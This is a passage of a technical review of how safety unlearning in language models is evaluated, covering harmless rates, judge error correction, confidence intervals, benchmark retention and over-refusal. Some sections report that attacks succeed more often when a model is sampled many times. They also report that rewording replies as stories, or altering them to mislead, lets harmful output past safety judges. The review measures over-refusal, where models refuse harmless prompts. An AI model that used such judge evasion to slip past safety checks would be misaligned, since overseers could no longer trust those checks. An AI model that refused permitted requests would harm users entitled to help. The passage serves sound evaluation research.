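| RMU | No, only hazardous documents | No | Yes | Yes, changes three layers | Gibberish on the hazardous subject |
| Circuit Breakers | Yes | Refusals, if the model already refuses | Yes | Yes, trains small added matrices | A refusal if the model already gives one, otherwise text that breaks down |

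## The harmless rate and how to read it

To test an unlearned model, researchers give it a set of harmful prompts and have a judge model label the replies. If the judge labels $N_{\text{ok}}$ of $N$ replies harmless, then

$$\text{harmless rate} = \frac{N_{\text{ok}}}{N}, \qquad \text{harmful rate} = 1 - \text{harmless rate}$$

The attack success rate is the harmful rate on a set of attack prompts. Chen and colleagues report harmless rates for WPN, Yao and colleagues report harmful rates, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed Safe Unlearning, report attack success rates. WPN's best harmless rate of 95.8 per cent is equivalent to a harmful rate of 4.2 per cent.

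The conversion works only if each prompt gets one reply. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), standard evaluations of attacks count a success if the judge flags any of the replies a model gives. If each reply is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a harmful rate of 2 per cent would then have an attack success rate of 64 per cent over 50 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between things that aren't comparable. Two rates should at least come from the same prompts, judge and number of attempts.

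### WPN's three prompt sets

Chen and colleagues drew WPN's 500 training prompts from those the original model had answered harmfully. This left three sets for testing: the training prompts, the remaining prompts that the original model had answered harmfully, and the prompts it had answered harmlessly. The last set is for checking whether unlearning spoils replies that were acceptable before.

The table gives the harmless rate on each set after unlearning with WPN.

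| Model | Failed prompts, used in training | Failed prompts, kept out of training | Prompts the original passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 89.5% | 88.2% | 98.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 95.8% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.5% | 83.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 74.3% | 68.9% | 91.2% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 64.4% | 62.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 87.3% |

The headline harmless rate of 95.8 per cent comes from the best of six models. The average across the six is about 79 per cent on the training prompts, and the two larger GPT-Neo models still gave harmful replies to more than a third of the prompts they had trained on. WPN had the highest harmless rate on only three of the six models. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, plain gradient ascent reached 83.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that gradient ascent often achieves its harmless rate by repeating meaningless characters, so they also combine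 the harmless rate with benchmark scores in a single number.

The results on unseen prompts are more encouraging, staying within about five points of those on the training prompts. On OPT-1.3B, the harmless rate is slightly higher on the unseen prompts, at 96.8 per cent. WPN therefore did more than suppress 500 particular answers. However, the unseen prompts come from the same dataset and failed the same test, so the results only show that WPN generalises to similar questions.

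### The selection effect

The original models score 0 per cent on the failed prompts and 100 per cent on the passed ones, because Chen and colleagues sorted the prompts by those models' own replies. These scores are a poor baseline because a language model usually picks its tokens at random, so it may answer a prompt harmfully once and harmlessly the next time. Some prompts are in the failed set only because the model happened to give a harmful reply when it was tested.

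Suppose that a prompt draws a harmful reply with probability $q$, which varies from prompt to prompt. If the unchanged model answered all the prompts a second time, its expected harmful rates would be

$$\text{failed set: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}, \qquad \text{passed set: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-q]}$$

For example, suppose $q = 0.9$ for half the prompts and $q = 0.2$ for the other half. On the second attempt, the harmless rate would rise from 0 to about 23 per cent on the failed set and fall from 100 to about 72 per cent on the passed set. The model would seem to have improved on one set and worsened on the other, although it had not changed.

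The evaluation lacks a control that resamples the original model on all three sets. Without it, we can't tell how much of WPN's improvement on the failed prompts comes from unlearning. The same omission makes the results on the passed prompts look worse than they should. After unlearning, GPT-Neo-1.3B gave harmful replies to 13.2 per cent of the prompts it had previously answered harmlessly. The training may have damaged the model, or the original model might have done the same on a second attempt.

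If the model always picks the most likely token, resampling is no use because it gives the same reply every time. But even light training on unrelated text can change which of two almost equally likely replies the model gives, so a better control in that case is a copy of the model trained for as long on ordinary text. Yao and colleagues included a control of this kind and found that training on ordinary text accounted for much of the drop in OPT-2.7B's harmful rate.

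Chen and colleagues could reduce the problem with figures they already have, by combining the rates for the failed and passed sets. Together these sets make up all the candidate prompts, so the combined rate doesn't depend on how the prompts were sorted. Suppose GPT-Neo-1.3B originally failed on half of them. If the unseen prompts represent the failed half, its overall harmful rate would have fallen from 50 to about 26 per cent. That is a real improvement, but smaller than the fall from 100 to 38 per cent on the failed prompts alone. If the original model had failed on fewer than about 18 per cent of the prompts, the unlearned model would have had a higher overall harmful rate than the original.

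### What a judge counts as harmless

A model that has lost the ability to write can get a perfect harmless rate, because the judge model only checks replies for harm. Chen and colleagues used beaver-dam-7b, a judge from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers. *FanarGuard* (2025), which compares several safety filters, describes the judge's labels as covering 14 categories of harm. Whitespace and strings of nonsense fit none of these categories, so they count as harmless.

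Other judges have similar rules. The judge from *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests and attacks, is a version of Llama 2 13B that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a reply carries out the requested behaviour. Under its instructions, reproduced in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), vague or very short replies do not count as a "yes". This rule is sensible for testing attacks, because an attacker gains nothing from gibberish, but it means the harmless rate does not measure the quality of replies.

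Whether gibberish counts as a failure makes little difference for a model that still writes normally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared an automatic judge with a trained human annotator on 200 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. The two agreed on 80 per cent of replies when gibberish didn't count as a failure and on 79 per cent when it did. After gradient ascent, when most replies may be gibberish, the choice of rule could decide the result.

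Yao and colleagues used a judge trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the same dataset that supplied their forget set. They expected this to make the judge accurate, and it probably does help with ordinary answers to questions like those in the dataset. But the judge and the forget set depend on the same human labels. If the annotators overlooked a type of harm, the model wouldn't unlearn it and the judge wouldn't detect it. The WPN experiments have this weakness too, and in them the judge also selected the training prompts. Any harmless replies it flagged by mistake went into the failed set, where a slight change of wording could later count as a success.

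### Correcting a rate for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can estimate the true harmful rate from the observed one. Let $\theta$ be the true rate. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. The observed harmful rate $p$ contains the harmful replies that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags wrongly:

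$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for language-model judges.

Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 94.5 per cent for the HarmBench judge. Suppose that this is both its sensitivity and its specificity, and that it reports a harmful rate of 7 per cent. The corrected rate is

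$$\theta = \frac{0.07 + 0.945 - 1}{0.945 + 0.945 - 1} = \frac{0.015}{0.89} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 per cent. Most of the apparently harmful replies would be false alarms. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still score 5.5 per cent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the bias changes direction at 50 per cent. An observed fall from 53 to 7 per cent would correspond to a true fall from about 53.4 to 1.7 per cent, so judge error of this kind makes unlearning look less effective than it is.

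False alarms distort results more when a test counts a single success among many attempts as a success overall. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with a specificity of 94.5 per cent would flag at least one of 50 harmless replies as harmful about 94 per cent of the time. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one attack that relied on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction.

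The correction fails when the observed harmful rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. In the example above, an observed rate of 3 per cent gives a negative answer. One would normally report this as zero, but it may mean that the judge's error rates on these replies differ from the assumed ones. Blank replies, for instance, probably cause few false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23, which no formula could recover from the judge's score of zero.

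Sensitivity and specificity also usually differ. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language-model judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. A judge that makes this error would penalise a model that refuses helpfully but not one that outputs blanks.

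### Evidence on safety judges

Later tests of the HarmBench judge found accuracy below the original 94.5 per cent. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that the judge agreed with human labels on only 82.5 per cent of HarmBench's own validation set. The set is small, with 596 pairs, each labelled by three people, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026). HarmBench's developers tracked the judge's accuracy on this set as it rose over 15 rounds of training, so any figure from the set could be somewhat optimistic.

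*JailbreakBench* (2024) found 78.3 per cent agreement and a false-alarm rate of 26.8 per cent on 300 other prompts and replies. Many of the false alarms came from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with the human labels more than 90 per cent of the time.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four judges on 100 examples from the same collection, half of them harmful.

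| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

With these error rates, the HarmBench judge would label 22 per cent of a perfectly harmless model's replies as harmful. But the error rates depend on how the replies are written. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the same replies as stories, without changing how harmful people found them, the HarmBench judge missed 36 per cent of the harmful ones. Replies altered to mislead the judges caused much larger errors. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four judges, missed every harmful reply altered this way.

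Unlearning also changes how a model writes, so a judge's error rates measured on the original model may not apply afterwards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to worry about this. It compares four judges with people's labels on 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only a little over half the time. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

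These results overstate how bad judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged replies (about 22 per cent) were actually harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The paper also warns that the incoherent replies of models trained with Circuit Breakers may be even harder to judge, but it didn't test any.

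Judges disagree with one another too. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured agreement between pairs of classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Most pairs scored below 0.20, probably in part because the classifiers define harm differently. Some were built to detect toxic language, which polite instructions for a crime don't contain. The kind of harm matters as well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice.

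Newer judging methods are only partly better. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (October 2026) introduces the semantic reconstruction game and compares its scores with human scores between 0 and 1. Its average error was 0.147, against 0.338 for StrongREJECT, an established judge, but asking a language model to judge the reply gave errors of 0.165 to 0.191. A judge can also have a low average error while missing every harmful reply, if such replies are rare. If 2 per cent of a model's replies are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless is right 98 per cent of the time.

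The best remedy is to have people label some of the unlearned model's own replies and estimate the judge's error rates from those labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse error rates from another model only if the judge behaves the same way on both, and that the correction becomes unstable when $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is small, as it is for a weak judge. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent, they needed about 200 human labels to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide, even with unlimited test replies.

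### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty about prompts that weren't in the test. Yao and colleagues tested 200 prompts from each set, so a harmful rate of 1 per cent means two harmful replies. A standard 95 per cent interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

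If two of 200 replies are harmful, the reported harmful rate is 1 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.6 per cent. The true rate could therefore be more than three times the reported one.

On new prompts, gradient ascent left OPT-1.3B with a harmful rate of 3 per cent (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.4 per cent), and adding mismatched answers left it with 7 per cent (4.2 to 11.4 per cent). The intervals overlap, so the test is weak evidence that one version removes more harm than the other. But the fall from 53 per cent before unlearning is far too large to be chance.

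For WPN on OPT-1.3B, a harmless rate of 95.8 per cent on 500 prompts has a confidence interval of 93.7 to 97.2 per cent. The rate on unseen prompts, 96.8 per cent, lies inside that interval, so the apparent improvement needs no explanation.

A result of zero needs an interval too. If a model gives no harmful replies to 100 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 4 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 prompts with no harmful replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses this problem of rare events. These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Two hundred rewordings of 20 questions would provide much less information than 200 different questions.

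Sampling error and judge error add up. In the earlier example, the corrected harmful rate was 1.7 per cent. If it came from 200 prompts and the judge's error rates were known exactly, the simple form of Lee and colleagues' interval would run from zero to about 5.7 per cent. If the error rates were instead estimated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies labelled by people, the upper end would be about 8 per cent. Xu and colleagues ask unlearning studies to report every score with its evaluator, a reference, a sampling budget and an estimate of uncertainty. The WPN results have a named evaluator but no resampled reference or interval.

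### Diversity, fluency and perplexity

The harmless rate counts blank replies as harmless, so researchers need other measures to detect them. Yao and colleagues' diversity score, the share of unique tokens, catches repeated characters but not nonsense made of many different words.

They also report fluency, defined as the perplexity of the reply under the original model. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so they replace the score with "not meaningful" when more than 80 per cent of the generated text is one repeated character. This happened with plain gradient ascent on both OPT models.

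The original Llama 2 7B has a fluency score of 0.799, which can't be a perplexity because perplexity is never less than 1. The published fluency scores are probably average losses, in which case 0.799 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2. OPT-1.3B's perplexity would then have fallen from about 14.2 before unlearning to 4.5 after ascent with mismatched answers. This drop doesn't show that its writing improved, since short or formulaic replies are also easy to predict.

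Chen and colleagues measured perplexity with BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, on 1,500 replies from each model. Invented words sometimes produced values in the tens of millions, so they limited every score to between 1.2 and 1,000. They also set blank replies to 500. The averages therefore depend partly on these choices. If a tenth of a model's replies were blank and the rest scored 10, the average would be 59, which would suggest that all the replies were mildly awkward. Reporting the share of blank replies separately would be clearer.

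Zhang and colleagues use perplexity for a different purpose, to measure how unlikely a model is to write harmful answers. They had an open model without safety training write such answers, then measured their perplexity under the model being tested. High perplexity is desirable here because it means the tested model is unlikely to write that text.

The perplexity of harmful answers can distinguish models with identical harmless rates. On 100 harmful questions outside the training set, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO and another trained with Safe Unlearning both gave no harmful replies. Yet the harmful answers had a perplexity of 589,000 under the Safe Unlearning model and only 2.2 under the DPO model, hardly more than the 1.71 before safety training. The DPO model had learned to prefer another reply, but once it had begun to write a harmful answer, the rest of the text was almost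 as probable as before.

A high perplexity still applies only to the particular answers tested, like the high loss in Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent experiment.

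## Measuring whether the model keeps its other abilities

Benchmark retention is the share of the original model's score on general tests that remains after unlearning. Researchers run the same tests before and after, and report either the difference in percentage points or the ratio of the two scores. The later score means little without the earlier one, because a model that gets 50 per cent on a science test after unlearning may have scored the same before or much higher.

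### WPN's nine benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested WPN's effect on general ability with nine benchmarks, which they sort into three kinds:

- Linguistic reasoning: HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.
- Common sense: Winogrande asks what an ambiguous word refers to, and COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect.
- Scientific reasoning: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, PIQA covers everyday physics, MathQA has mathematical word problems, and PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about medical research.

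The WPN paper's abstract claims an average loss of less than 2 per cent. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the nine tests and the change when LAMBADA is left out.

| Model | Before | After WPN | Change, in points | Change without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 42.7% | 40.1% | −2.6 | −1.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 51.5% | 48.7% | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 53.8% | 49.5% | −4.3 | −4.0 |
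| GPT-Neo-125M | 43.4% | 42.8% | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 49.7% | 50.1% | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 52.3% | 52.3% | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The average loss across the six models is about 1.7 points, so the claim holds if "2 per cent" means two percentage points. The loss is about 3.4 per cent of the original scores. However, the paper's main text makes the claim about the OPT models specifically, and all three lost more than two points.

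The GPT-Neo models lost almost nothing on average across the nine tests, but only because their LAMBADA scores rose by between 4.9 and 7.7 points. Their average on the other eight tests fell slightly. Chen and colleagues call the higher average on GPT-Neo-1.3B interesting but don't explain it. Some of the change may come from further training of any kind rather than from unlearning.

WPN still did much less damage than the alternatives on most models. On OPT-1.3B, gradient ascent with a KL term reduced performance by 6.9 points, and gradient ascent alone reduced it by 12.6.

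### Correcting for chance

Most of these tests are multiple choice, so a model that has lost every relevant ability still gets some answers right by guessing. MathQA questions have five options, so guessing scores 20 per cent on average. The six original models scored between 21.4 and 23.3 per cent, which suggests they had hardly any mathematical ability to lose. Gradient ascent cut OPT-2.7B's LAMBADA score from 64.4 to 0.1 per cent, but its MathQA score only fell from 23.0 to 21.8. A stable MathQA score is therefore no evidence that unlearning preserved these models' mathematical ability.

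A better measure counts only the part of the score above guessing. If $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, then

$$\text{retention above chance} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - c}{A_{\text{before}} - c}$$

OPT-1.3B's score on HellaSwag, which has four options, fell from 39.7 to 38.7 per cent:

$$\frac{38.7 - 25}{39.7 - 25} = \frac{13.7}{14.7} \approx 93\%$$

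On ARC-Easy, its score fell from 55.2 to 47.9 per cent:

$$\frac{47.9 - 25}{55.2 - 25} = \frac{22.9}{30.2} \approx 76\%$$

Without the correction, the model would seem to have kept 87 per cent of its ARC-Easy score. The table gives the same calculation for all nine tests.

| Test | Guessing | Before | After WPN | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 39.7% | 38.7% | 93% |
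| LAMBADA | about 0% | 58.7% | 52.7% | 90% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 77% |
| COPA | 50% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 85% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 55.2% | 47.9% | 76% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 24.4% | 25.8% | not meaningful |
| PIQA | 50% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 89% |
| MathQA | 20% | 23.3% | 22.4% | 73% |
| PubMedQA | 33% | 57.8% | 54.6% | 87% |

The correction works badly when the original score is close to chance. OPT-1.3B started slightly below chance on ARC-Challenge, so the formula gives a meaningless negative figure. The 73 per cent for MathQA depends on a difference of less than one point. Small tests are unreliable too. COPA's validation set has 100 questions, so the model's drop in score there amounts to four answers.

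Besides guessing at random, a model can score points without understanding the questions by always giving the most common answer. More than half of the correct answers in PubMedQA are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 55 per cent. OPT-1.3B scored close to that both before and after unlearning.

Guessing would score about 31 per cent on average across the nine tests. OPT-1.3B kept about 87 per cent of its performance above that level, OPT-2.7B 81 per cent and OPT-125M 78 per cent. OPT-125M, the smallest of the three models, kept the smallest share even though its average score fell by the fewest points.

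### WPN's combined score

Chen and colleagues combine the harmless rate $H$ and the benchmark average $A$ in a weighted sum:

$$PA = 0.2\,H + 0.8\,A$$

The harmless rate was given a smaller weight because it reached 95.8 per cent in the experiments, while the benchmark average never exceeded 55. This difference in range is a reason to put the two measures on a common scale, but it doesn't show how much harmlessness should count relative to general ability.

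On OPT-2.7B, which method gets the higher combined score depends on how the harmless rate and the benchmark average are weighted. WPN has a harmless rate of 85.5 per cent and a benchmark average of 49.5, while gradient ascent with a KL term has 93.5 per cent and 45.9. WPN scores higher with the published weights (56.7 against 55.4) but lower with equal weights (67.5 against 69.7). Gradient ascent scores higher once the weight on the harmless rate exceeds about 0.31.

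WPN leads by only 56.2 to 56.1 on prompts kept out of training, and a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.2 would reverse that lead. Chen and colleagues describe WPN as best on every model in this comparison, but it ties with plain gradient ascent at 52.4 on GPT-Neo-1.3B.

The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking of methods as much as the weights in the combined score do. On OPT-2.7B, WPN averages 3.6 points more than ascent with a KL term. Without LAMBADA, one of the nine benchmarks, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points and WPN loses on the combined score even with the published weights, so the ranking is fragile. There is still a good case for keeping LAMBADA, because a model can't gain points on it by guessing and it detects broken language well.

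The combined score also rewards guessing. A model that answered every harmful prompt with blanks and guessed on all nine benchmarks would score about 44.7, more than any of the six original models. The original models score lower partly because their harmless rate on these selected prompts is zero.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) combines the two goals differently. It averages its utility measures with the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. It then divides this average by the model's score on the forget set, where lower is better. The ratio becomes very large as the forget score nears zero. A model with a utility of 0.6 and a forget score of 0.1 gets 6, while one with a utility of 0.3 and a forget score of 0.02 gets 15.

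No formula can settle how much ability is worth giving up for a lower rate of harmful output. If a paper reports both figures, readers can decide for themselves, and a hospital may well decide differently from a games company.

### Free-form answers

A model can do well on multiple-choice tests and still write badly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using text about biological hazards as the forget set. It measured utility with three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and two tests that require written answers (GSM8K and IFEval). IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions.

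Models unlearned with NPO and related methods, which train a model away from its original predictions, lost far more on the written tests than on multiple choice. Those unlearned with RMU and related methods kept much more of their ability to write. Fan and colleagues understate the multiple-choice gap between NPO and RMU when they call the scores comparable. In another experiment in the same paper, the NPO model scored 46 per cent on MMLU and the RMU model 60 per cent. Multiple-choice tests detected some of the damage but did not show how much worse the writing had become.

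On one hazardous question, the NPO and RMU models picked the same wrong option when they had to choose a letter. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a string that looked like a username, and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant sentence. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed the logits for A, B, C and D down to similar low values. The highest logits belonged to the tokens that made up the gibberish, which a test that compares only the four letters doesn't measure.

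The same study found that DPO with refusals as the preferred responses stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K. These results suggest that it preserves utility better than NPO, an advantage that was not clear from their MMLU scores.

Simple tests can find the worst cases. *RA$^2$* (2026) had models write out the text of the correct option on 500 questions from each of two test sets, and counted replies that were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Gradient ascent produced such replies throughout, even when combined with ordinary training on a retain set. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, has a language model rate the unlearned model's fluency from 0 to 2 after each of a series of unlearning requests. With most methods the ratings fell as the requests accumulated, so if a developer expects many requests, testing after only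 one may overestimate how fluent the model will remain.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is another loss that WPN's benchmarks can't detect, because a model that only has to rank the options has no opportunity to decline. To measure it, researchers collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and count refusals:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless prompts tested}}$$

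*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) describes two collections of prompts for testing over-refusal, which is when a model refuses safe requests. XSTest contrasts 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 over-refusal prompts, plus toxic prompts as a control. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on over-refusal.

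Models over-refuse partly because harmful training prompts contain a lot of ordinary language. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies this by deleting only the explicitly harmful words from such prompts, and calls the remaining text a refusal trigger. The harmless questions that models wrongly refused had representations closer to those of the triggers than the harmless questions they answered did. A forget set of harmful prompts contains the same ordinary phrases, so unlearning could affect harmless questions in a similar way.

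Counting only refusals misses cases where an unlearned model responds with gibberish to a harmless question, such as one about household chemicals. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both refusals and degraded answers as damage, provided that the original model answered the question correctly.

### Harmless knowledge near the forgotten subject

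General tests contain few questions about any one subject, so they can miss severe damage in a small area. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage after unlearning 50 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, on subjects such as drugs and weapons. They took four keywords from each example and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, harmful instructions for mixing two substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then removed invalid questions and any that overlapped with the forget set, which left 161.

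One study trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with three methods until it gave no harmful responses to the forget set. It also tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, with 105 questions made from biology papers. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or unintelligible.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Average rating, nearby questions | Answers rated 1 |
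|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 53.5% | 6.70 | 7.26 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, ascent with mismatched answers | 51.2% | 5.08 | 3.45 | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B, ascent with KL term | 51.6% | 5.49 | 2.26 | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO with retain set | 53.6% | 6.04 | 3.66 | 31.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.5% | 7.26 | 7.85 | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.4% | 6.96 | 4.50 | 45.7% |

No model lost more than 2.3 points on MMLU, but depending on the model, about a third to three quarters of answers to harmless questions close to the unlearned topics got the lowest rating. MT-Bench, which requires written replies, showed more of the damage than MMLU did. The three methods used on Mistral-7B had only TruthfulQA as their retain set, so nothing in training specifically preserved the model's ability to answer harmless questions about drugs or weapons. A retain set closer to those topics might have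 reduced the loss.

Ko and colleagues also report that the RMU model's answers to 98.7 per cent of another set of questions got the lowest rating. They had used reinforcement learning to search for questions the unlearned model answered badly, and kept only those with the worst answers. The result shows that such questions exist well outside the obvious subjects, but not how often a user would come across one.

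Repairing the damage was difficult. Training one of the unlearned models on the questions it had failed improved its answers to nearby questions, but also raised the rate of harmful responses on the forget set from zero to 10 per cent with ordinary training and 90 per cent with a KL loss. Adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning the original model again kept harmful responses at zero, but the share of answers to nearby questions with the lowest rating went from 38.5 per cent to 8.1, then to 65.2 and 27.6 in successive rounds.

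Perplexity on ordinary text may help to locate this kind of damage with less work. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into three groups and measured how much gradient ascent raised their perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points in the group whose perplexity rose most, and by 3.6 and 2.9 points in the other two. The study tested only one model and one method, so perplexity is better used to decide where to test than to replace the test.

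### ConceptGuard

ConceptGuard has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 dual-use concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. For example, one pair contains a request for a script that steals user data and a question about how to protect such data. The harmful responses come from an existing dataset of GPT-3.5 outputs. GPT-5 wrote the harmless questions and answers, and two annotators checked a sample.

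Two judge prompts given to GPT-5.4 score the model's replies from 0 to 1, one for harmfulness on the harmful queries and the other for helpfulness on the harmless ones. The main measure, contextual separation, is the difference between the averages:

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harmfulness}$$

A model that answers everything gets a low score, and so does one that answers nothing.

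Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both the harmful and the harmless examples, then tried to make it unlearn the harmful ones. This is artificial, but as with TOFU, it allows a proper reference model, trained on the harmless examples alone. They tested gradient ascent, RMU, SimNPO and UNDIAL. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the frozen copy, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after reducing the probabilities of harmful tokens. The first three columns of figures are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

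| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation | Separation, Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Harmless examples only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
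| Harmless examples and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful behaviour but also most of the helpfulness. RMU had the highest separation of the four methods on both models, but only about half that of the model trained on harmless examples alone. RMU did better on larger Qwen models, with a separation of 0.37 at 7 billion parameters and 0.53 at 32 billion. However, the original 32-billion-parameter model already had a separation of 0.38, so not all of the 0.53 comes from unlearning.

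Results also varied by subject, so a good average does not guarantee a good result on a particular subject. The pattern differed between models. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on Qwen-2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

The original Llama's helpfulness score is suspiciously low for a model trained to follow instructions. Kale and Harris cut replies off at 375 tokens and told the judge to reward completeness, so a good but long answer might have lost marks. Fine-tuning on answers of about 200 words would teach the model to finish before the cutoff, which would raise its score without making it more knowledgeable. The model trained only on harmless examples is therefore a fairer comparison than the original Llama.

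Small differences between the methods may not mean much either. Kale and Harris didn't tune the methods' settings, and they describe the results as averages over three random seeds in one place and as single runs in another. They also wrote the test queries from the training responses, so the benchmark partly measures memorisation.

### What to compare the model with

People often fine-tune a model after its release, which makes it harder to say what counts as damage. Some developers add a defence during unlearning to stop this later training from restoring the forgotten material. A defence could do this by making the model bad at learning anything.

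Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, argue that the usual way of preserving a model's abilities encourages this. Let $\theta_0$ be the unlearned model, $\theta_\phi$ the same model with a defence added, and $\Delta$ the change in weights from some later training. To build the defence, a developer simulates $\Delta$ and trains the updated model $\theta_\phi + \Delta$ to keep its predictions on the retain set close to a reference. There are two candidates for the reference:

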